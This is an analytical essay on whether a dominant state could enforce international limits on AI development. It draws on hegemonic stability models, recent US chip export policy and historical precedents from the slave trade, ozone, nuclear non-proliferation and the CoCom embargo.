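With the 1975 sizes, the American benefit is 4.0, slightly less than the cost, so the United States would now lose 0.2 by paying for everything. Anyone who offered to share the cost without a partner would lose 2.1. The good is still worth 9.0 to the three players together, but "nobody pays" is now an equilibrium because no player can do better by acting alone. The United States and Europe could both gain by sharing the cost, but they would have to agree to do so, and until then the good might not be supplied.

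Goods that cost less are easier to supply but can lead to more disputes over who supplies them. If the good cost 2.4 and agreement cost nothing, the model would have four equilibria at the 1975 sizes, with either the United States bearing the cost alone or any two of the three players sharing it. The good would be supplied in each equilibrium, but each player would have a reason to commit early to free-riding.

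The model's fit with history is less impressive than it looks, because Hausken and Plümper chose the cost of 4.2 instead of measuring it. With that cost, it stopped being worthwhile for one state to provide the good alone in about 1968, which they regard as consistent with the usual view of American decline. Any cost between 4 and 5 would have put the change somewhere between 1960 and 1975. They also acknowledge that economic size is only a rough measure of a country's interest in open trade. The useful general lesson is that a small fall in one state's share can end provision even when the good is worth just as much to the group as before.

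Snidal was more optimistic about hegemonic decline. In his formal models, a weaker hegemon could lead to an outcome that was better for the group and more fairly distributed. He thought hegemonic stability theory wrongly assumed that other states could not act collectively. In Hausken and Plümper's model, other states can share the cost of the good, but the amount of the good is fixed, so an extra contributor can only add bargaining costs.

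### When does coercion pay?

Hausken and Plümper also let the hegemon press others to contribute. If it makes one other player pay, the hegemon bears two-thirds of the total cost, including the cost of coercion, and the other player bears one-third. With x for the cost of coercion, the hegemon prefers coercion to paying alone if

(2/3)(4.2 + x) < 4.2

which means x < 2.1. Coercion has to cost less than half as much as the good itself. The more expensive the good is, the easier this condition is to meet, so one should expect hegemons to be most generous with cheap goods. A benevolent hegemon in this model may simply be one that finds coercion too expensive.

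By the same arithmetic, coercion might still get the good provided in 1975. Suppose x is 1.5, so the total bill is 5.7. The United States pays 3.8 and gains 0.2, while Europe pays 1.9 and gains 1.6. Japan free-rides and gains 1.5. All three do better than if nobody paid, and Europe does better than it would by sharing equally, although it would still rather contribute nothing. This result depends heavily on the assumption that Europe pays only a third of the bill, and a hegemon able to set the shares itself could demand much more.

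### Would a hegemon rather exploit the others?

Conybeare objected that a hegemon may gain more by exploiting weaker states than by serving them. In trade, for example, a very large buyer can use a tariff to push down the price that foreign sellers receive.

Suppose a hegemon makes no steel and imports 100 tonnes at $10 a tonne. It then imposes a tariff of $2 a tonne. Foreign producers cannot easily replace such a large customer, so they cut their price to $9, and buyers in the hegemon pay $11 and import 90 tonnes. Those buyers lose about $95, but the government collects $180, so the hegemon as a whole gains $85. The foreign producers lose $95, which leaves the world $10 poorer, but the hegemon has no selfish reason to remove the tariff, at least until other countries retaliate.

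Conybeare also denied that free trade is a public good. Tariffs and quotas can keep particular states out of a market. The states inside compete for the benefits, as Hausken and Plümper summarise him. If he is right, a hegemon has less need to supply open trade to everyone and more opportunity to demand something in return for access.

Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replied that the critics had overstated their case. Part of her argument, which the review essay *The foreign policy of a declining power* (1991) summarises, draws on the behaviour of dominant firms. A firm that charges the highest price it can get attracts competitors, so it may do better in the long run by charging less, a strategy economists call limit pricing. Similarly, a hegemon that exploits its trading partners gives them a reason to build their own industries, so it too may hold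 back.

Gowa also doubted that a small group could easily take the hegemon's place. Punishing a country that breaks the rules is a burden, so each member would prefer to leave it to another, and the members would first have to agree on which of several arrangements to enforce.

The review essay disputes all of this. A hegemon that wanted to discourage foreign industry would keep its tariffs on manufactured goods and remove them only on food and raw materials, which is far from free trade. Before 1914, European countries dealt with rule-breaking through a network of bilateral treaties and imposed punitive tariffs on any country that broke one.

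Conybeare's logic is sound, but the gains from exploitation were probably small in the best-known case, nineteenth-century Britain. Gowa cites estimates of how much national income Britain gave up by choosing free trade over the most profitable tariff. Donald McCloskey put the loss at 4 per cent at most. Douglas Irwin put it at about 0.5 per cent in the very short run and much less over longer periods. He found that Britain gained overall if one counted the tariffs that other countries cut after seeing its example.

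A hegemon able to stop other states from training advanced AI systems could use that power to win markets for its own companies or to keep the best systems for itself, and it could describe either policy as a safety measure. It might also restrict access even when selling would be more profitable. Webb and Krasner describe a security version of hegemonic stability theory in which powerful states limit trade, at some cost to themselves, if they fear that others will gain more from it and become a threat. That concern applies more strongly to AI than to goods such as steel.

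Gowa's argument about competitors also applies here. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model a hegemon that threatens to cut off trade and finance. Other countries respond by reducing their dependence on it, and the hegemon can gain by committing itself to limited coercion, because this keeps them in its network. In an earlier version, they stressed that a hegemon's power rises disproportionately as it approaches complete control of an input. A state that relies on chip controls should therefore worry that even a modest alternative supplier could greatly reduce its influence.

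A government that wanted to enforce AI limits for decades would have a selfish reason to use its power sparingly, since overusing it could eventually drive customers away. This reason weakens if the government expects the contest over AI to be settled within a few years, because losing customers later would matter much less. Whether a hegemon tries to exploit its position may depend more on that expectation than on the size of its economy.

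### Excludable access, shared safety

A hegemon can withhold access to AI chips, models and cloud computing, since suppliers can refuse to serve a customer, but it can't withhold safety from an AI catastrophe. Stone and colleagues treat this as a question of how hard it is to exclude others from a good. In their military example, the United States could not feasibly have threatened to abandon Monaco to the Soviet Union for failing to contribute to the common defence.

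The excludable benefit can help persuade states to contribute to the shared one. Haggard and Simmons mention the precedent of nuclear nonproliferation agreements, under which states that joined could receive technical assistance. In Olson's terms, this assistance was a selective incentive.

Suppose a follower loses 5 by holding back, gains 1 in safety from its own restraint, and gains 7 from everyone else's restraint. If the others hold back anyway, the follower gets 7 by carrying on and 7 + 1 − 5 = 3 by joining them, so it carries on. A reward of 5 for holding back or a penalty of 5 for carrying on would persuade it to hold back. It would end up with 8 under the reward and 3 under the threat of the penalty. Both are better than the 0 it gets when nobody holds back.

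A government that thinks the danger is slight might value everyone else's restraint at only 2. The reward would leave it with 3. Under the penalty it would still comply, because refusing would leave it with −3, but complying would leave it with −2, which is worse than having no limits at all. So whether coerced restraint benefits a weaker state depends on how dangerous AI is, and governments disagree about that. The hegemon may believe it is forcing others to accept a benefit, while they believe it is simply holding them back.

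A hegemon has to keep paying a reward for as long as it works, while a threat is most burdensome when it fails and the hegemon has to carry it out. Rewards can also encourage the behavior they are meant to prevent. If the United States paid states not to build dangerous systems, some might start building one in order to be paid to stop.

### Two ways to lead on AI

A benevolent hegemon would limit its own developers, give away safety research, and share computing power and the benefits of advanced AI. Safety research is the easiest of these to share, at least when it does not also make systems more capable. Sharing computing power is harder because a state could use donated chips to train the systems that the limits are meant to prevent. The hegemon could instead keep the chips at home and let other countries use finished models, so that it could watch for misuse and cut off access. But the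 recipients would then depend on a supplier that could change its terms, and the arrangement would start to look like a means of control.

A coercive hegemon would deny chips to states that refused limits, attach conditions such as inspections to the chips it did sell, and penalise anyone who helped others get around the rules. To do this, it would need to know a great deal about who holds chips and how they use them.

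| | Benevolent | Coercive |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the hegemon | Restraint at home, plus whatever it gives away | Detection, lost sales, damaged relations and any punishments it carries out |
| Burden on others | None, unless they accept conditions | The AI development they give up, which may exceed what they gain in safety |
| Monitoring needed | Little for shared research, much more for shared compute | Extensive, and against states that want to hide |
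| Typical failure | Others keep building, and the hegemon tires of paying | Others evade the controls or find new suppliers, or the hegemon abuses its power |

In Hausken and Plümper's model, a hegemon coerces followers into helping fund a good it could fund alone, so if coercion is too expensive, it can act benevolently and fund the good itself. The model doesn't account for goods like AI restraint, which consists largely of the followers' own compliance. A hegemon that falls back on benevolence may therefore get very little restraint.

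### Rewards and controls in American policy

Recent American policy has mixed the two approaches, though for other purposes. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered exports of advanced chips to the whole world. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes how the rule divided countries into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions. Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, remained barred from buying the chips. Each country in the large middle group could receive the equivalent of up to 50,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, between 2025 and 2027, and could double that limit by signing an agreement with the United States.

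Cloud companies that met strict security and reporting standards could exceed the national caps. In return, American companies had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States. The rule still kept the largest data centres out of much of the world.

The offer to double a country's limit shows how hard it is to tell rewards from threats. Another 50,000 chips were a reward compared with the cap, but earlier controls had not covered India, so from its point of view the United States had created a limit and then offered to relax it. India and Israel complained about their exclusion from the favoured group. The Carnegie Endowment recommended admitting more partners to that group and giving other countries a clearer route into it, which would have made the scheme more of a reward. It also recommended a much lower threshold for sales without a licence, because a buyer could set up several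 shell companies and collect the allowance for each.

Smuggling was also a problem. In 2023 Washington extended its controls to the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. Negotiating with each country separately would also have been hard. The Carnegie Endowment points out that the Biden administration needed months to help broker a single deal between Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. A coercive hegemon needs officials as well as power, and it would need many of them to negotiate dozens of agreements on AI limits.

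The Commerce Department announced the repeal of the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, so nobody found out how many governments would have accepted its terms.

President Trump's executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which relied more on rewards than on coercion. It invited groups of companies to offer foreign buyers packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The government would help with finance and diplomacy, but the exports still had to comply with American export controls. The stated aim was to spread American technology and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. The program is less coercive than an export cap, but it is commercial promotion, and buyers would pay for what they received.

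Neither policy aimed to limit AI development worldwide. The Diffusion Rule tried to keep the most powerful computing clusters in the United States and allied countries, and did not limit what American developers could build there. The Exports Program aimed to put more American AI into more countries. That could give Washington something to withhold later from a state that refused limits, but it would also increase the amount of hardware those limits had to cover.

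## How well have dominant states enforced restraint before?

Models can show when a hegemon would benefit from coercing other states, but not how often hegemons have succeeded at it. The most thorough tests of hegemonic stability theory concern trade and finance, where the hegemon wanted other states to open their markets. To limit AI, a hegemon would instead have to make other states hold back. Dominant states have tried to impose such restraint on the slave trade, ozone-depleting chemicals, nuclear weapons and technology sales to the Soviet bloc.

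### Trade and finance

In his 1976 article, "State Power and the Structure of International Trade", Krasner tested the theory that trade is more open when one state is dominant. He measured openness by the ratio of trade to national income, the level of tariffs, and how far trade stayed within regional blocs. He divided the years since 1820 into six periods, and the theory fitted three of them. Trade opened while Britain rose, closed somewhat in the late nineteenth century as its lead shrank, and opened again under the United States after 1945. But trade also opened between 1900 and 1913, when Britain was declining, and closed between the world wars, when the United States was already the strongest economy. After 1960 it stayed open although the American lead was narrowing. Krasner explained these exceptions by arguing that states keep their old policies until a crisis forces them to change.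 As Webb and Krasner later conceded, nobody had worked out how long this delay should be, and without that the theory can fit almost any result.

Webb and Krasner repeated the exercise for the decades after 1945. The American share of world trade fell from 33 per cent in 1948 to 24 per cent in 1980, then recovered to 28 per cent by 1986. Trade did not close in response, and its volume grew 1.45 times as fast as output in the 1960s and still 1.38 times as fast between 1980 and 1987. If anything, regional blocs became looser. Latin America's share of North America's trade dropped from 15.6 per cent in 1963 to 9.6 per cent in 1986. Tariffs almost disappeared as an obstacle among rich countries, but by 1983 quotas and similar barriers affected about 27 per cent of their imports. No comparable figures exist for the 1950s, so nobody can tell whether protection as a whole rose or fell.

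Finance fits the theory worst. Governments took the biggest steps to free capital movements in the 1970s and 1980s, after the American decline, though capital should have moved most freely in the 1950s if openness depended on American dominance. Net international bank credit grew from $12 billion in 1964 to $1,485 billion in 1985, about 26 per cent a year, or twice the growth rate of trade.

Webb and Krasner preferred to fix the theory by giving more weight to its security version. The countries that opened their markets to one another were all American allies, so they had little reason to fear each other's gains. The United States meanwhile restricted trade with the Soviet bloc. This version is more useful for thinking about AI because it predicts that a hegemon will be open with allies and restrictive with rivals.

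More trade statistics would not settle the matter, because they would still come from only two hegemons, Britain and the United States. The two countries differed in much besides size, and anything else that set the 1950s apart from the 1930s, such as fresh memories of the Depression, could explain why trade opened. Individual attempts at enforcement are more informative because they show whom the hegemon pressed, what means it used, and how the target responded. There are few of these as well, and historians have mostly studied the famous ones.

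### The Atlantic slave trade

Britain campaigned against the Atlantic slave trade from 1807 to 1867, starting by restraining itself. Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic, and in 1805–06 British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in British colonies. Britons expected other countries to follow quickly, but for decades those countries took over the business instead.

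Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimated that Britain's campaign against the slave trade killed about 5,000 Britons, mostly through disease, and cost an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. Norway, the most generous aid donor in the late twentieth century, gave about 1 per cent. Enforcement through patrols, diplomacy and courts took just 0.05 per cent of British national income. Most of the rest came from giving up slaving and slave labour while competitors kept both, which meant lost business for shippers and exporters and higher sugar prices for everyone. The estimate of these losses is less certain because it depends on a guess about how British trade would otherwise have grown, but enforcement was clearly the smaller expense.

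The leakage was severe. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25 per cent, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210 per cent. The slave trade shrank from roughly 77,000 people a year in the 1790s to an average of 52,500 between 1811 and 1850. But by the late 1840s it was back to about 78,000, so others had made up for all of Britain's withdrawal, even though the Royal Navy had increased its West African patrols from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about thirty. British consumers were partly responsible, because demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba rose sharply after Parliament ended the extra duties on foreign sugar in 1846.

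International law protected merchant ships in peacetime, so Britain could not search or seize foreign slave ships without permission from the country whose flag they flew. From 1814 it negotiated treaties one by one and sometimes paid for them, as when Spain received £400,000 under its treaty of 1817. By 1826 the United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil had agreed in principle to end the trade, but none had accepted terms strict enough to work. Britain wanted a mutual right of search, joint courts to try captured ships, and the power to condemn a ship that was equipped for slaves but carried none. As long as Britain could not search ships under one major flag, captains could switch to it, and many switched to the American one.

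Britain then turned to force, but only against weaker states. It began searching Portuguese ships without permission in 1839 and got a satisfactory treaty three years later. In 1850 its warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and within months Brazil was enforcing its own ban on slave imports. Britain backed down against stronger states. In 1841 it gave up a claim to check ships flying the American flag, and in 1845 it had to suspend a search agreement with France because seizures of French ships had caused an outcry. The quarrel also helped end its alliance with France. The United States agreed to mutual searches only in 1862, during its civil war, and Cuba banned slave imports in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with about 80 per cent of the elimination of the trade, and independent French and American decisions with the rest. *Myths and lessons of liberal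 intervention* is more sceptical of the campaign as a model, and concludes that liberal states should use force sparingly.

Britain did not pass Olson's test, since the campaign made it poorer and brought no noticeable material benefit. Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's persistence to domestic politics. The core of the movement was Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England and saw slavery as one of several national sins for which God would punish the country. They made up about 21 per cent of voters after 1832. This was usually more than the gap between the two main parties, so neither party could risk losing their support. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of the parliamentary votes on ending the patrols, which found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the dominant reason for supporting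 the patrols. The two accounts are compatible, since close elections help explain how abolitionists who acted on conviction got the policy they wanted.

A government might therefore enforce AI limits that weren't in its country's narrow self-interest, if enough of its voters cared. But it would be unwise to rely on this, because Kaufmann and Pape found only one clear case of a state sacrificing so much for a moral cause abroad, and they think it happened because abolitionists were trying to redeem their own society.

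### The ozone layer

The ozone case is the clearest numerical test of whether a state would gain by restraining itself alone. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers.

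In its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), the United States Environmental Protection Agency estimated what the Montreal Protocol's cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals were worth to Americans, and what would happen if the United States made the same cuts alone. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) used these figures, as reported by Barrett, to explain American policy.

| | No limits | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
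|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States, $bn | | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Cost to the United States, $bn | | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit, $bn | | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Extra American skin cancer deaths, millions | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The money is in 1985 dollars, and the deaths are among people born before 2075. In Olson's terms, Vi was $1,373 billion and C was $21 billion, so the United States would have gained about 65 times what it paid even if every other country had free-ridden. The EPA discounted future benefits at 2 per cent a year and valued an avoided death at $3 million. Under the much harsher assumptions of a 6 per cent rate and a $2 million value, the benefit of acting alone was $19 billion, still more than the cost of $5 billion.

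By acting alone, the United States would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. About half the ozone layer would have been gone by 2100 either way, but the loss in 2075 would have been 27 per cent instead of 50 per cent, and that delay would have saved about 1.2 million American lives. A state that slowed AI development by itself might also find the delay worthwhile, though nobody has estimates of AI risk nearly as good as these.

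Cutting CFCs alone was worthwhile for the United States, but a treaty was far better. Because other countries' use of CFCs was growing, a treaty added $2.2 trillion to the American benefit and nothing to the American cost. Those countries had less reason to cut. European governments wanted only a freeze, and Britain in particular was protecting Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest producers. Poorer countries used few CFCs, expected to need more, and pointed out that richer ones had caused the problem. As DuPont, the largest CFC producer, warned, any country that stayed out could enjoy the repaired ozone layer and also attract factories from countries with limits.

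The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and financial help, initially $400 million. It also restricted trade with outsiders, which the OECD describes as novel. This reduced leakage directly, because a factory that moved to a country outside the agreement would lose its customers inside. But Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to have an effect may lack credibility and legitimacy. Cutting off a trading partner hurts one's own buyers, so the partner may not believe the threat. The threat was easier to believe with CFCs because the trade was small and substitutes were on the way.

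The treaty did not need every country to join. When the EPA assumed that no more developing countries would join, it found that the treaty would still prevent about 3.6 million of the 3.7 million deaths. The rich countries were thus close to being a k-group. But this result depends on the EPA's assumption that developing countries outside the treaty would partly follow the big markets toward substitutes, so their CFC use would grow only half as fast as otherwise. In effect, the EPA assumed that leakage would be negative. That was reasonable for refrigerators, since few manufacturers want to keep making an obsolete kind for a few small markets. It would be risky to assume the same for AI, because a country outside the limits might gain an advantage by building what others had given up.

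A huge net benefit did not produce agreement in Washington either. According to White House papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), the Interior Department, the budget office and the trade representative all tried to weaken the American position. In May 1987 the Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical, estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would bring benefits about 100 times its cost. The estimate helped win over undecided officials, and in June President Reagan sided with the State Department and the EPA. The State Department also warned that if the talks failed, courts would probably force the EPA to impose limits anyway, and American companies would then face restrictions that their foreign competitors did not.

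These papers support Sunstein's view that national self-interest drove American policy, but the figures in the table cannot have caused the decision, because the EPA published the first version of its analysis three months after the treaty was signed. American policy had also begun to change much earlier. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1983 it asked other countries to adopt the same ban, which would have cost the United States almost nothing because its own ban was already in place.

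### Nuclear weapons

The United States first tried to control nuclear weapons by agreement. Its Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works. The arrangement that lasted was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons while the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, those members got access to civilian nuclear technology and a loose promise that the five would work toward disarmament. The leading nuclear states therefore mainly restrained others, whereas Britain had given up the slave trade before it pressed other countries to do so.

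The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still had to be enforced. Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) that American effort was a major reason why states joined the treaty and later accepted stricter rules. The United States usually needed little more than diplomacy to persuade states closely tied to the order it led, but with states outside that order it had to use rewards and threats that took more effort and resources.

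The threats worked best on states that depended on American protection. In the mid-1970s the United States pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant that could extract plutonium for bombs. It also stopped Taiwan's weapons work, first in the 1970s and again in 1988. Sanctions that the United States imposed have a much poorer record, but Nicholas Miller argues in *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) that this record is misleading because, since the late 1970s, governments that depended on the United States have known that sanctions would follow a weapons programme, so most never started one. Suppose ten states consider building a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters the seven that depend most on the United States. The other three go ahead, the United States sanctions them, and one gives up. Counting only the imposed sanctions gives a success rate of one in three, although the policy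 stopped eight of the ten states.

American pressure was not enough while other suppliers were willing to sell. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on conditions for nuclear sales. Instead of signing a treaty, each government applied these guidelines through its own export laws. The arrangement could work only because few countries sold the most sensitive equipment and nearly all of them took part.

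Because the Soviet Union took part, this may not have been hegemonic enforcement at all. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the two superpowers enforced the rules together. Each would have preferred exceptions for its own friends, but restrained them so that the other would do the same. The superpowers also cooperated directly in 1977, when the Soviet Union told the United States about what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa. Western governments pressed South Africa to stop, and it did not carry out the test, though it went on to build six bombs. If Coe and Vaynman are right, non-proliferation is evidence that two rivals can enforce restraint on everyone else, but much weaker evidence that one state can do so alone.

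Nine states now have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The difference can't all be credited to enforcement, because many of the states he had in mind may never have wanted a bomb enough to build one. The failures are easier to explain. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its nuclear programme, then resumed it two years later because it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Pakistan went on to build the bomb, as did North Korea, which had never depended on American trade or protection.

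### The technology embargo on the Soviet bloc

The closest precedent for restricting AI chips is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies, eventually 17 countries, used it to keep strategic technology from the Soviet Union and its partners. CoCom had no founding treaty. Officials met in Paris to agree on lists of goods, and any member could veto another's request to sell something on the lists. Each government had to enforce the controls itself.

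The embargo was meant to harm the states it targeted, so it was not a global public good. But within the alliance it created the usual incentive to free-ride. Every member was safer if the Soviet Union lacked advanced equipment, but each wanted its own companies to make the sales. The United States bore more than its share of the cost. Webb and Krasner note that its exporters faced stricter controls than their Western European and Japanese competitors, and that the policy still caused considerable tension with the allies.

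In CoCom's early years, the United States could make a powerful threat because its allies relied on its money. The Battle Act of 1951 provided for cutting off aid to countries that sold banned goods to the Soviet bloc, but Washington never carried out the threat. In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno gives coercion a smaller role than one might expect. The allies accepted a very broad embargo during the Korean War, when they too feared a Soviet attack, and won a much shorter list in 1954, after the war had ended. Mastanduno thought CoCom worked best when it focused on items of clear military value and the United States followed the rules itself. It weakened in the 1970s, when American officials often asked for exceptions for their own companies.

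Lisa Martin reached a similar conclusion in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), which combined a statistical study of economic sanctions with several case studies, including Western technology controls. Other countries were more likely to cooperate when the leading state accepted substantial costs, because this made its commitment believable, and when an international institution had called for the sanctions.

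The gas pipeline dispute of 1982 fits her argument. The Reagan administration tried to obstruct a Soviet pipeline to Western Europe by banning American companies, and European companies that used American designs, from selling equipment for it. The year before, Reagan had lifted an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union. The Europeans complained that he was asking them for a sacrifice he had spared American farmers. Their governments backed the companies that had signed contracts, and Reagan withdrew the ban within five months.

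The United States had more success with individual companies. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The sales caused an uproar in Congress when they became public in 1987, and Congress later barred the companies responsible from the American market. Japan tightened its export controls. The American market was too valuable for a large exporter to risk, and a government could give way on one company's sales without abandoning its own policy.

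There is no reliable estimate of how much CoCom slowed the Soviet Union. Soviet computers remained years behind Western ones, but central planning was probably a large part of the reason, and Soviet agents obtained a good deal of Western technology by theft or through front companies. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet threat that had united them was gone. Members of the arrangement that replaced it cannot veto one another's sales, which is one reason recent disputes over chip controls have been hard to settle.

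### Which conditions does AI share?

The table breaks the four cases into episodes, because most of them include both successes and failures.

| Episode | Did the others hold back? | How much the enforcer wanted it | Leverage | Ways around the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Brazil, 1850 | Yes | Strongly, because of voters at home | Naval force against a weak state | Few, since the navy could act in Brazilian ports |
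| Britain and the United States, before 1862 | No | Strongly, but not enough to risk war | Little | The American flag protected slave ships |
| Ozone, from 1987 | Yes | Strongly, with benefits far above the cost | Trade restrictions and payments | Few, and substitutes made evasion less attractive |
| United States and South Korea, 1970s | Yes | Strongly | Military protection and trade | Few, once France lost the sale |
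| United States and Pakistan, 1980s | No | Less than it wanted help in Afghanistan | Aid, which it had restored | Smuggling and foreign help |
| CoCom's core military items | Mostly | Strongly, and its allies agreed | Protection, aid and market access | Theft and front companies |
| Gas pipeline, 1982 | No | Strongly, but it spared its own farmers | Control of American designs | European companies could still deliver |

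Success in these seven episodes depended less on the enforcer's overall power than on whether it put the goal ahead of its other aims, and whether the target depended on it and had no one else to rely on. Britain had the strongest navy in the world when it gave way to the United States, and the United States was about as powerful when it stopped Taiwan's nuclear programme as when it let Pakistan's continue. Seven episodes cannot establish a rule, but they make it unsafe to infer from American strength alone that the United States could enforce limits on AI.

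Advocates of AI limits draw on the nuclear case more than any other, and Hatz lists several objections critics have raised to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is digital and harder to detect, private companies do much of the research, and its development is fast and unpredictable. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, while few dispute what a nuclear bomb can do.

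In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson defend the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. They point out that all computation is physical and needs equipment, space and energy, and that American controls on advanced chips already resemble those on nuclear equipment. AI's civilian uses are not a decisive difference, since the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, also deals with medicine and agriculture. The paper attributes the success of non-proliferation to American leadership combined with an agency that other states could trust. In 2003, for example, the agency's head contradicted the United States by reporting that inspectors had found no nuclear weapons in Iraq. Some of Backovsky and Bryson's opponents hold that American efforts to contain nuclear technology did more than global cooperation. If so, the nuclear case would be a better precedent for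 hegemonic enforcement, though not necessarily for a new agency.

Their point about physical equipment is a good answer for training, but it is less convincing once the model exists. A thief can copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and leave the original in place, which is impossible with enriched uranium. Hatz thinks the nuclear analogy can be useful even when it fails, because it is worth knowing that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

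AI has the concentrated supply that made nuclear export controls and CoCom possible, and the other states in the chokepoint coalition largely depend on the United States for protection. Leading AI developers and their customers also value the American market, as Toshiba did. But AI lacks the cheap substitutes that helped with CFCs and, so far, the shared fear that held CoCom together. The United States has not accepted for its own developers the kind of limit it would ask of others, and the pipeline dispute and CoCom's troubles in the 1970s suggest that allies would notice the discrepancy.

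The greatest difference from these cases is that China, the main target of AI restraint, is much stronger and does not depend on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for their survival, and Brazil could not fight the Royal Navy. The precedents for coercing a state as strong as China are discouraging. Britain never forced the United States to allow searches of its ships, and the Soviet Union helped enforce non-proliferation instead of submitting to it. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw an advantage in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

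## How far can control of the chip supply limit AI development elsewhere?

China does not rely on American protection, but its AI developers have relied heavily on chips that American companies design and a Taiwanese company makes. Refusing to sell those chips is probably the strongest pressure the United States can put on a state of China's size without using force. It works only if China cannot get enough chips elsewhere or do without them.

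### Denial and surveillance

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the general mechanism in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Finance, communications and trade run through networks, and in many of these a few hubs carry most of the traffic because new users want to join the hub that others already use. A state with legal power over a hub can cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect") and can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect").

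One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records and trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure, and Iran found it much harder to collect payment for its oil. On this account, a state that has a hub can use it this way only if it also has laws and agencies that can give orders to the companies running it.

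A bank uses SWIFT every time it sends a payment message, but a chip is sold by its maker only once, and the maker then has no automatic way of knowing where it is or what it is computing. A state that controls the chip supply therefore has strong power to block future purchases but limited knowledge of what happens to chips already sold. Cloud computing is closer to SWIFT, because customers who rent processing power rely continuously on the data centre's operator, who can see who is paying and can end the service at any time.

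### From lithography machine to data centre

The most advanced AI chips are made with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. Each costs well over $100 million. The mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany and the light source from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, so ASML depends on an American plant to build them. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one of these machines to China, although ASML has sold Chinese factories many machines of an older type.

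TSMC installs these machines in Taiwan beside equipment from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research and from Tokyo Electron of Japan. TSMC then makes processors to its customers' designs and packages each one with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Other companies assemble the finished chips into servers, and data-centre operators link thousands of servers into a cluster. The shares below are approximate and are for 2025.

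| Stage | Leading firms | Home state | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Netherlands | The only seller |
| Coating wafers for that process | Tokyo Electron | Japan | Nearly the whole market |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | About 70% of contract chipmaking revenue and around 90% of the most advanced processors |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (the first two), United States | Nearly the whole market, with SK Hynix selling more than half |
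| Design | Nvidia | United States | At least 80% of revenue from AI chips sold on the open market |

Google and Amazon also design AI chips, mainly for their own data centres, so Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power is smaller than its share of sales. Huawei is the leading designer in China.

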